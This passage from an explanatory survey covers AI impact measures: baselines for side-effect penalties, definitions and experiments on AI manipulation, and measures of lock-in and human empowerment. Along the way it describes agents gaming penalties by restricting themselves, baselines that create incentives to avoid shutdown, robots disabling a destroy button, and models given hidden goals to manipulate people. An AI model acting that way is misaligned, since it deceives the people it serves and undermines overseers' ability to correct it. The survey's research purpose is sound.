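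Suppose the red button is worth 0.9ⁿ to a robot *n* squares away. Moving from 7 squares away to 3 raises this value from 0.48 to 0.73, and the impact measure penalizes the robot for the increase even though its task does not involve the button.

Now suppose the robot can block one of its own movements for a while, so that it can't reach the red button soon from anywhere on the short route. It incurs one penalty for the lost ability, then walks straight to the blue button without further penalty. If this is its best option, the robot gives up an ability it was never going to use, purely to reduce its penalty.

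An agent that would give up reward to restrict its own later choices is dynamically inconsistent, because it disagrees with its future self about what to do. In principle, this leaves it open to exploitation that takes its reward and gives nothing in return. Armstrong argues that the other two baselines have the same flaw. Both compare the robot with one that never moved and is still 7 squares from the red button, so the robot again benefits from making sure it can't reach the button any sooner.

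One reply to the post accepts the example but adds that such restrictions can be useful, because the agent might gain power only in a narrow way instead of in general. The example also depends on the deviation measure, which is based on the robot's own abilities. If the penalty instead compared facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, a robot would probably gain little by blocking its own movements. So the example shows a problem with these baselines when they are combined with a measure of the robot's abilities, but perhaps not with the baselines alone.

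### Other candidates for the default

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Alex Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default instead of doing nothing. On the winding road, a simple driving policy would stay in its lane and keep the coffee in the cup, so spilling it would again count as a deviation. If the simple policy also stopped at red lights, the stepwise baseline would penalise running them.

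This baseline does not penalize the agent for any mistake the simple policy also makes. If the simple driver spills coffee on every sharp bend, the agent may do so too. Someone also has to train a sensible policy for each setting, so the penalty no longer works without knowledge of the task, which was much of its appeal. Turner suggested this baseline but reported no experiment.

A related suggestion is to compare each new state with the current one. Running over a pedestrian would then count as a large change even if it was about to happen by default. Turner likes this baseline but says it creates a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because a running agent would count being switched off as a large change.

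Another possible baseline is what people expected the agent to do. This is closer to how people ordinarily judge impact. A commuter doesn't count ordinary traffic as an impact on her, because she expects other people to drive. She would count it if the baseline were that they never left their garages, since she could then drive at 120 miles an hour. But an expectation is itself a counterfactual, because applying it means working out what would have happened if things had gone as expected. People may also have conflicting expectations, or feel surprised by something they think they should have predicted. Expectations are therefore a helpful guide to what feels like an impact, but a poor basis for a penalty that a program has to compute.

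A more concrete baseline is available when an agent can hand decisions over to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to use the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. For the car, this would mean that the human drives, which is much safer than nobody driving. However, this baseline would require predicting what the human would do, and it would not count any harm that she would also have caused. Kosoy's proposal concerns how well an agent performs, so using it to measure side effects would extend it.

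Some of the trouble comes from comparing two exact courses of events. Weather is chaotic, so almost anything an agent does could change next month's storms. An agent that predicts well would foresee more of these changes and incur a larger penalty, until doing nothing seemed the safest choice. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on election day and happens to swing a close election as a result. They don't want this to count as high impact, because the AI could not have foreseen it.

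They therefore compare probabilities, as in their formula for R. If the chance of a storm is 5% whether or not the agent acts, the agent receives no penalty, even if its action changes which storms occur. Lindner and colleagues recommend this approach, but in 2021 they knew of no impact measure that implemented it. It would reduce false alarms from chance events but would not help with the winding road, because doing nothing there would very likely lead to a crash.

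None of these baselines settles how to treat other people's reactions. Suppose a robot moves a vase to another table, where a visitor picks it up and smashes it, which he would not have done otherwise. An inaction baseline penalizes the robot for the broken vase, which gives it a reason to limit what visitors can do. A designer could exempt the effects of people's own choices, but then the robot could avoid the penalty by persuading or threatening a visitor into breaking the vase for it.

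### What has been proved

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues formally define interference. They remove the task reward, so the agent receives only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy.

Their own method rewards an agent for how quickly it could complete a random future task from its current state. On its own, this would encourage the agent to take the sushi off the belt, since some future tasks might involve sushi. They therefore add an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. If the real agent needs *n* steps for a future task and the imaginary one needs *n*′, the reward for that task in a deterministic environment is proportional to

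γ^max(n, n′).

With γ at 0.9, a task that takes the real agent 2 steps and the imaginary one 5 contributes 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the real agent gains nothing from being faster than the imaginary one. If the real agent needed 8 steps, the contribution would fall to 0.43. The imaginary agent never completes a task that requires the eaten sushi, so the contribution is zero whatever the real agent does, and the real agent has no reason to touch the dish.

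Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in any deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy, which rules out interference under their definition. The theorem doesn't cover environments with chance events, and it assumes a given baseline policy, the choice of which they leave to future work. It also doesn't rule out offsetting. In deterministic environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with inaction since the start as the baseline, and in 2018 an agent using a discounted version of that combination put the vase back on the belt.

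Each of the three main baselines fails in at least one environment, and the proposed repairs all depend on the designer getting something else right, such as the task reward, a causal graph or the length of a period. This work does not prove that every possible baseline must fail. Krakovna is fairly optimistic, arguing in her post that, given a well-specified task reward, a version of inaction since the start could penalise delayed effects and avoid interference without tracking how much time has passed. It remains an open question whether any baseline could meet every reasonable requirement without such help.

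Later work has not settled on a replacement for the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, on the grounds that it penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction. Lindner and colleagues cite a 2020 study that applied attainable utility to more complex environments, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says impact measures are limited to relatively simple settings such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment.

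Some recent tests of language models avoid the baseline problem by specifying the harm in advance. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows a model an animal in its path and the price of avoiding it, and records whether the model pays. Every model in the study drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Such tests cover only harms that their designers thought of, while impact measures were meant to detect the harms that designers did not anticipate.

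## Manipulation and the choice a person would otherwise have made

An agent that loses points for breaking a vase could still talk a visitor into breaking it. To rule this out, a designer needs a definition of manipulation. Under a counterfactual definition, manipulation is making people choose what they otherwise would not, while under a process-based definition it is bypassing or subverting their reasoning, whatever they choose.

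The European Union's AI Act combines both ideas. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken". This condition appears in both the provisional agreement, which Algolia's *Article 5* reproduces, and the official text. The technique must also result in significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

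The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate.

Process-based definitions come mostly from philosophy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting the facts. It draws on the philosopher Robert Noggle, who holds that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state". Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives a person evidence and leaves them free to reject it.

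Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead emphasise concealment. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) reports their view that manipulation is influence the victim is not aware of or could not easily become aware of. Klenk asks what has to be hidden, since it could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was produced. If it is the last, every chatbot message not labelled as AI-written might count as manipulation.

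Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each one reveals some cases and misses others. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. This pressure can be open, so a detector built to find concealed influence could miss it. A detector built on Akbulut and colleagues' list of manipulative cues would probably flag it as an appeal to guilt. Klenk prefers an indifference criterion, under which influence is manipulative if whoever exerts it doesn't care whether it gives the person good reasons.

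### Good advice, failed attempts and decided voters

Suppose a town is about to vote on giving an AI system permanent control of its water supply. A resident plans to vote yes. The system then accurately explains to her that the town could never take control back, so she votes no. A definition based only on whether the system changed her choice counts this as manipulation. A process-based definition does not, because the system gave her a good reason and she was free to check it.

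Requiring the changed choice to be harmful would not fully repair the counterfactual definition, because honest mistakes would then count as manipulation. Suppose an AI system gives a family its best estimate of the risk of a flood, but the estimate is too low and they stay at home as a result. The advice changed their choice and harmed them, but the system did not manipulate them in any ordinary sense. The AI Act avoids this result because it also requires a manipulative technique.

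Suppose the system shows a resident a forged flood forecast, but she checks the river gauge and votes as she had planned. On the counterfactual definition, she was not harmed. Akbulut and colleagues would say that the attempt harmed her anyway, because it did not respect her ability to decide for herself. Process-based definitions can disagree here. If manipulation requires a faulty state of mind, the system only tried to manipulate her. The Act is also hard to apply, because it covers techniques whose objective is to distort behaviour, but the same sentence requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.

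Failed attempts at manipulation matter for detecting harm even if they hurt nobody, because the system may have shown the same forecast to a thousand residents, and most of them won't check the gauge.

Finally, suppose the forged forecast reaches a resident who was going to vote yes anyway. As in the case where honest forecasts would also have won the vote, the system is at fault only under a process-based definition. The counterfactual definition could also detect an effect on her if it compared beliefs as well as votes, because the forecast may have made her more certain of her vote and harder to persuade later.

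| Case | Changed choice only | Process-based definition | AI Act, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice changes a vote | Manipulation | No manipulation | Not banned |
| A forged forecast fails | No manipulation | Manipulation, or an attempt at it | Unclear |
| A forged forecast reaches someone who had already decided | No manipulation | Manipulation | Probably not banned |

A process-based definition gives the more plausible answer in all of these cases. Its weakness is that somebody has to say which ways of influencing people are illegitimate. Klenk notes that dressing up for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulation. A definition that counted all influence except rational argument as manipulation would include it.

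### What the uninfluenced choice would be

The counterfactual definition has to specify what a person would "otherwise" have chosen, and no realistic alternative is free of influence. Without the system, the resident might have asked a brother-in-law who sells pumps, or read a newspaper whose owner wanted the vote to pass, and either might have misled her in the same direction. Compared with a world where that happened, a forged forecast makes no difference to her vote.

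A designer could compare her vote with the one she would have cast after an honest answer from the same system. But the system could answer honestly in many ways, and her vote could depend on whether the answer began with the lower water bills or the loss of control. Nobody has ever observed a choice made after unlimited reflection with all the facts, so although that may seem a better standard, the designer would have to guess how she would vote.

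The AI Act's wording suggests a partial solution. The changed decision has to result from an impaired ability to decide, and this process-based condition suggests a natural baseline, which is the decision the person would have made with that ability intact. In the forged forecast case, one would remove the forgery and keep the rest of the conversation. This works well for a single lie, but it is much less clear what to remove when a system has spent months learning how to please someone.

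### When the system changes what people want

Comparing choices also requires a standard for judging which was better for the person. Usually, the standard would be her own preferences, but a system can change those too.

Suppose a news app can show a reader either local news, which she rates at 6 points an article, or outrage articles, which she rates at 4. After a month of outrage articles, she rates local news at 3 and outrage at 9. Each outrage article leaves her 2 points worse off than a local one would have by her original preferences, but 6 points better off by her new ones. The harm formula that compares an outcome with the outcome of a default action therefore gives opposite answers depending on which preferences it uses.

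Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that an app trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to cause this kind of change, since it gains if its users become easier to satisfy. They propose that designers estimate these shifts before deployment and penalise an app for moving preferences outside a safe range. One option is to base that range on how the user's preferences would have developed without the app's interference. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. As before, though, the designer has to decide what the user would have seen without that interference.

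Using her original preferences avoids that question, but it has the same flaw as the starting-state baseline for side effects, which penalises changes that would have happened anyway. A reader who came to enjoy opera through patient exposure would count as worse off each time she attended one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways to define a system's goal when preferences can change. They find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious, and conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

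Another approach is to remove the system's reason to influence people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that the designer mark some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning the agent should not use them as a means to its goal. Training then rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through those parts.

In the news example, the delicate part is the reader's taste. Suppose a local article earns 6 clicks today and changes nothing else. An outrage article earns 5 clicks today and shifts her taste, which brings 20 more clicks over the month. An ordinary system counts all 25 clicks and shows the outrage article, while a system that ignores effects through her taste counts only 5 and shows the local one.

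This removes the incentive to influence her taste, but not necessarily the influence. If the outrage article earned 7 clicks today, both systems would show it, and her taste would shift by the same amount. The method also requires a causal model that separates the clicks due to her existing taste from those due to the change in her taste. A designer using it would still need a way to detect influence that the system exerts without an incentive.

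### The opening position as a baseline

Experiments on AI manipulation also have to choose a baseline. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's position at the start of the conversation. The benchmark tests 13 language models on 1,000 scenarios each, in four-turn conversations with GPT-4o playing the user. Each tested model receives a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses.

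A separate GPT-4o judge then reads the conversation, including the tested model's private reasoning. It scores 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10 and gives the user a resistance score from 0 (complete capitulation) to 1 (full independence). The judge is instructed to identify the user's opening stance and assess how far that stance shifted. A change in how the user understands the risks counts as a shift, but hesitation alone does not.

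Many of these users ask for help because they are stuck. In one scenario, a man close to retirement can't decide between safe savings and investments that might lose money. Good advice would probably change how he understands the risks, so a judge applying the instructions literally could score it as a loss of resistance. The instructions mention resistance to covert manipulation, and a careful judge might make an exception for honest explanations, but the instructions include no guidance on how to do that.

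Across models and types of scenario, more manipulation went with less resistance, with a correlation of about −0.89. This is weaker evidence than the size of the correlation suggests, because the same judge scored both from the same transcript, and a judge that rated a conversation as manipulative may also have been more likely to rate the user as giving in. The simulated user's instructions also gave it a 30% to 60% probability of wavering whenever the model targeted its weaknesses, so part of the effect came from the experiment's design. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for differences in how each annotator used the scale, human annotators' manipulation scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the judge's.

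### A neutral agent as a baseline

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had one option that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. The control was a neutral agent that tried to benefit the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden objective, and a third agent had the hidden objective and a set of psychological strategies for pursuing it.

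| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| To a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% for harmful financial shifts with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative one.

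The neutral agent also changed many people's choices. In the financial scenarios, 60% of choices made with it moved either to the best option or to a harmful one. The manipulative agent moved 61.4% of financial choices to a harmful option, measured from people's opening positions. That share was 33 percentage points higher than with the neutral agent, or about 27 points higher using the abstract's figures.

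The neutral agent is the better baseline for measuring the effect of the hidden objective, because both groups talked to an AI and had a chance to reconsider. But the study had no group that decided without an AI agent, so it cannot show what people would have chosen on their own. Some of the harmful shifts with the neutral agent may have come from bad advice, and others from people changing their minds after further thought.

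### One-sided cards as a baseline

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation, with nine studies and 10,101 participants. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants stated their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. The public policy studies used policies of national interest. The finance studies asked people to choose between two invented investment funds, and the health studies asked them to choose between two invented supplements.

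About a third of participants talked to a model that had instructions to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal (explicit steering). Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use such cues (non-explicit steering). This second model had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The rest read information cards instead of talking to an AI.

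The cards were one-sided too. In the health studies, for example, participants in the card group saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of one-sided influence, and finding no difference between them would not mean that the AI had no effect on anyone.

For people who started out neutral or on the side that the model or cards favoured, a belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to that end of the scale, such as from 40 to 15. For people who started on the other side, the measure was whether the belief crossed the midpoint. Akbulut and colleagues also recorded whether people made a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and whether they gave up or staked part of a bonus payment.

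They report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in the AI group by the odds in the card group. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after explicit steering and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 after the cards. The odds ratio is (316/328) ÷ (99/489), or about 4.76. A ratio of 1 means that the AI did as well as the cards. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Domain and steering | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
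|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, explicit | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Public policy, non-explicit | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance, explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Finance, non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
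| Health, explicit | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Health, non-explicit | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The AI was clearly better than the cards at changing beliefs about policy and finance, but its effects on behaviour were smaller. In health, half of the people who talked to the model with non-explicit steering strengthened their belief, compared with 58% of those who read the cards (odds ratio 0.73).

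Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on these topics than in the other domains. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

The percentages behind the odds ratios show how much the cards matter. These are the shares of people in each group whose belief became stronger:

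| Domain | Cards | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 55% |
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 42% |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 50% |

With explicit steering, the AI strengthened beliefs least often in finance, but its odds ratio was highest there because the cards it was compared with worked so badly. In health, most people in both groups strengthened their belief, which an odds ratio near 1 does not show. Neither measure reliably ranks how dangerous the AI is in each domain. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of the raw percentages, and the odds ratios depend on how well the cards worked. With weaker health cards, the same conversations could have looked much more manipulative.

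Results also differed between countries, most often between India and the other two. The tests comparing countries pooled the conditions, so they show that people in India changed their beliefs and behaviour at different rates, but not that the AI's effect relative to the cards was larger or smaller there.

| Evaluation | Baseline | What the comparison leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | The simulated user's opening position | Whether good advice or manipulation caused the shift |
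| Sabour and colleagues | A conversation with a neutral AI agent | What people would have chosen without an AI |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided information cards | How far the cards themselves moved people, and how much was due to having a conversation |

Even a perfect baseline would leave some uncertainty about individuals, because a difference between groups gives only a range for how many people's choices the system changed.

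### Can a detector look for manipulative cues?

A detector that reads conversations for signs of manipulation would not need a baseline. Akbulut and colleagues tested this approach by having a language model search the public policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. The detector found at least one cue in 30.3% of the tested model's responses with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering.

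One version of the model used cues in more than three times as many responses as the other, but the two changed beliefs about policy at similar rates. People were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

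Explicit steering did strengthen more beliefs in finance, and in health it worked better on both measures of belief. Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in those domains, so nobody knows whether the cues were responsible.

Sabour and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since adding psychological strategies to a hidden objective barely changed how many people switched to a harmful option. Yue and colleagues found that some of the most common strategies in their simulations had little or no association with lower resistance, while rarer ones such as emotional blackmail were strongly associated with it.

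If manipulation is a wrong in itself, a detector is right to flag an appeal to guilt even when the appeal fails. If a detector instead uses cues such as appeals to guilt because they are easier to measure than changes in people's choices, the evidence that they track those changes is poor. A developer could halve the number of cues in a model's messages without reducing the model's influence.

Part of the problem is that a list of cues covers only some of what process-based definitions count as manipulation. The model with non-explicit steering hid its goal from the people it was advising. On the view of Susser and his co-authors, this might make the whole conversation manipulative, even if no message contained a cue. The relevant evidence would be in the model's instructions, which are not available to a detector that reads only the conversation. By the same standard, the cards may have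 been manipulative, because participants did not know that the researchers had selected them to favour one side.

Cues are also hard to recognise. Akbulut and colleagues' automated judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between experts and laypeople was slightly below chance.

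Detecting manipulation can still help if the person being influenced learns about it in time. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics as they occur and explains what hidden incentives they may serve. In an experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Those who used the interface shifted their beliefs towards the agent's objective 78% less than those who talked to the agent without it.

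The effect is large, but the interface disclosed the agent's possible incentives as well as its tactics, so the labels on the tactics may account for only part of it. Smith and colleagues caution that poorly calibrated warnings can make people distrust AI in general. Because everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative agent, it could not show whether the same labels on an honest agent would lead people to reject good advice.

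## Lost autonomy and lock-in as loss of reachable futures

People can lose control over their lives even if nobody manipulates them. Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply so well that the council lets its own engineers go. Ten years later, nobody in the town knows how to run the pumps, although the system never gave anyone false information. Researchers usually call this lost autonomy or lock-in.

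Autonomy has at least two meanings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) cite Prunkl's (2024) distinction between autonomy as agency, which is the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world, and autonomy as authenticity, which is pursuing goals that are truly one's own. A council without engineers has lost agency. A resident who votes however a chatbot tells her to still has agency, because she could vote differently, but her vote may no longer be authentic.

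Lock-in can affect beliefs as well as institutions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs is dominant and persistent. In the paper's formal model, a belief is locked in when it has become irreversibly entrenched.

### Lock-in without an alternative past

As the water vote showed, a town is locked in if it can no longer reach the alternatives, whatever its past. Two towns could have the same contracts, the same passwords and no engineers, even though one council lost control of its water last year and the other never had it. Both now have the same chance of ever running their own supply, so a detector would classify them the same way.

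Applying the definitions that Qiu and colleagues use involves determining whether a belief is dominant now and forecasting whether it will persist. These definitions also don't depend on what people would have believed if nobody had built the AI.

This is a strong argument against treating lock-in as counterfactual by definition. It also applies to autonomy understood as agency, since a person has or lacks a capacity now. It does not apply to authenticity, and even for lock-in, somebody has to decide which alternatives count and who must be able to reach them.

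### Measuring what is within reach

Reachability, which is the highest probability of ever getting from one state to another, also has a version that takes time into account. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from state x to state y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over all policies. Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.9, and the council could regain its water after ten years of litigation that it was certain to win. The reachability of a council-run supply is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Without discounting it is 1, so an undiscounted measure would ignore the ten years.

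Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max{R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0}.

The sum runs over all states y in the model, and |S| is the number of states. The result is the average fall in reachability. A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing, so gains do not offset losses.

Attainable utility replaces the states with a list of reward functions, each of which scores states by a different goal:

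d(s; s′) = (1/|L|) Σ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|.

Here |L| is the number of reward functions on the list, and Vᵣ is the highest total discounted reward that an agent could get under reward function r. This version counts gains as well as losses. The result depends heavily on which reward functions are listed. Suppose that handing over the water leaves the attainable price unchanged but reduces attainable accountability to voters from 1 to 0. The deviation is 0.5 if the list has one reward function for price and one for accountability, but about 0.09 if it has ten for price and one for accountability.

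Both measures need a baseline state, but empowerment does not. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel between a person's actions and the states that follow. In a one-step setting it is

E = max I(A; Z),

where A is the action, Z is the resulting state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much the action reveals about the result. A person who can choose reliably between two outcomes has 1 bit of empowerment. If each choice led to the wrong outcome one time in ten, she would have about 0.53 bits, and if her actions made no difference, she would have none.

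### Five futures for the town's water

Suppose five bodies could run the town's water supply in 2035: the council, the county, a residents' cooperative, a private company or the AI system. In January, the council can still bring about any of these futures. In spring, the county closes its scheme to new members, which it would have done whatever the system advised. In summer, the council takes the system's advice to sell the pumping station and lay off the engineers, which rules out the council and the cooperative. By December, only the company and the AI system are left.

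To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat these futures as the only states that count, and give each a reachability of 1 if the council can bring it about and 0 if not. Relative reachability then gives three different losses for the same December:

| Baseline | Futures within reach in the baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The town in January | 5 | (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6 |
| December, if the system had done nothing all year | 4 | (4 − 2)/5 = 0.4 |
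| December, if the system had done nothing at the last step | 2 | (2 − 2)/5 = 0 |

The 0.6 includes the county's decision, which the system did not cause, and the 0.4 leaves it out. The last figure is zero because the options were gone before the system's latest action.

Counting the two remaining futures requires a world model but no baseline. The count is enough to trigger an alarm whenever the town has fewer than three options. But it does not show that the town lost anything, since a town that had only one option in January and gained another would also have two. Calling the result a loss requires a point of comparison, such as the town's options in January. To attribute the loss to the system, one must compare the result with what would have happened that year if the system had acted differently.

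The number of options can also stay the same while the options change. Suppose the company withdraws in January and a neighbouring city offers to run the water instead. The town still has two options, so its empowerment is still 1 bit. Relative reachability, with December as the baseline, counts the loss of the company as one future out of six, or about 0.17. Attainable utility, with one reward function for each future, gives 0.33 because it also counts the new offer.

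Replacing an option is often harmless. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. The residents might feel differently about exchanging a local company for a distant city. Neither a count of options nor a comparison that weights them all equally can distinguish these cases.

The number of options also depends on how finely the model divides them. If ten companies are bidding and the model lists each one separately, the town has eleven futures instead of two. Its empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 3.5, although a resident who wants the council to run the water is no better off.

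### Options for the system and options for the residents

The example assumed that the council was choosing between futures, but impact measures are usually based on what the AI system itself could reach. If the system controls the water, it could return control to the council tomorrow, so the system can still reach a future with a council-run supply. A penalty based on the system's options could therefore leave out the residents' loss of their own options. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this criticism of both relative reachability and attainable utility in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

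They had already proposed a measure of human power in an earlier paper. For each goal g that a person might have, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, estimate the probability V(g) that she would achieve it if she pursued it. Her power in state s is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Someone who can achieve any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, so the council has 1 bit in December. The exponent ζ is above 1, which makes reliable options count for more. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two outcomes, is worth 0 bits.

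This measure has no baseline in the past, but it does use hypotheticals about people. To calculate V(g), the AI system needs a model of what a resident would do if she had goal g, even if she has never wanted it. The model also has to include her mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that offering more options can therefore reduce a person's power. In their model of a person who chooses imperfectly, the best number of options is about

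(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β measures how reliably she picks the option she wants. With β and ζ both at 2, this gives about six options. Someone with twenty options would have about 0.65 bits of power, hardly more than the 0.63 bits she would have with two, because she would pick the wrong one so often.

They tested the measure in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from the square he wants to reach. The robot doesn't know his goal, and its only reward comes from increasing his power, with every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can learn to open up options without using a baseline or guessing what the person wants. But the environment had only one person and one obstacle, so the experiment did not test how the robot handles conflicts between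 people.

A measure of this kind can also reward lock-in. Suppose the residents have no influence over who runs the water. If an official picks one of the five futures by lot, each has a probability of 0.2, and with ζ at 2 the residents have −2.3 bits of power. If the official imposes the company instead, they have 0 bits, because one of their possible goals is now certain. Their measured power rises by 2.3 bits even though they have gained no control. Heitzig and Potham point out that certainty without control scores higher than chance without control, and they want the AI to reduce uncertainty. This is a serious flaw for detecting lock-in, because imposing one future removes any chance of the others.

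Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper describes another troubling incentive, which is that a robot that maximises human power would usually leave its pause button enabled but disable a button that would destroy it. A pause removes the robot's help for a while, but destroying the robot would permanently reduce what people can achieve. If some residents want the town to be permanently free of the robot, it would be closing off that future to preserve others. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve their goals. They are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase measured power.

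A designer could use the measure as a constraint instead of a goal. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting value, but they acknowledge that this constraint might be impossible to meet. It would also bring back the starting-state baseline and its problem with changes the agent did not cause. If the county's withdrawal reduced the town's power and the system could not make up for it, no action would satisfy the constraint.

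### Closing options on purpose

Every choice closes some options. A council that builds a reservoir in one valley usually cannot build it in another, so a rule against losing any option would stop it from building at all. Impact measures can weigh lost options against a task reward. A detector has no task reward, so it needs another way to distinguish using an option from losing it.

One reasonable approach is to measure whether people could reach the outcome they wanted, including by making irreversible choices. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes such choices because someone who could never make a final decision could not achieve many of her goals. Their robot may therefore ask for confirmation of an irreversible order, but it eventually obeys. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys at once,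 the discounted probability that she gets what she wanted is 0.89. One confirmation raises it to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly because of the extra delay.

Constitutions are a harder case, because their purpose is to take options away from future majorities. Suppose the town adopts a charter that forbids selling the water supply. Future councils lose the option to sell, but residents can rely on public water when they decide where to live. Relative reachability counts the lost option but not the gain in reliability. Heitzig and Potham's measure could count the charter as an increase in power, but as the lottery example shows, it could also favour a charter that nobody had agreed to.

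How the charter came about therefore matters. Most people would object much less to a restriction that residents adopted after an open debate and can amend than to the same restriction imposed by an AI system. Reachability covers whether residents can amend the charter, but neither counting their options nor comparing the town with how it was before the charter can show whether the process was open.

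Restrictions also give some people options at the expense of others. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham combine the power of individuals into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

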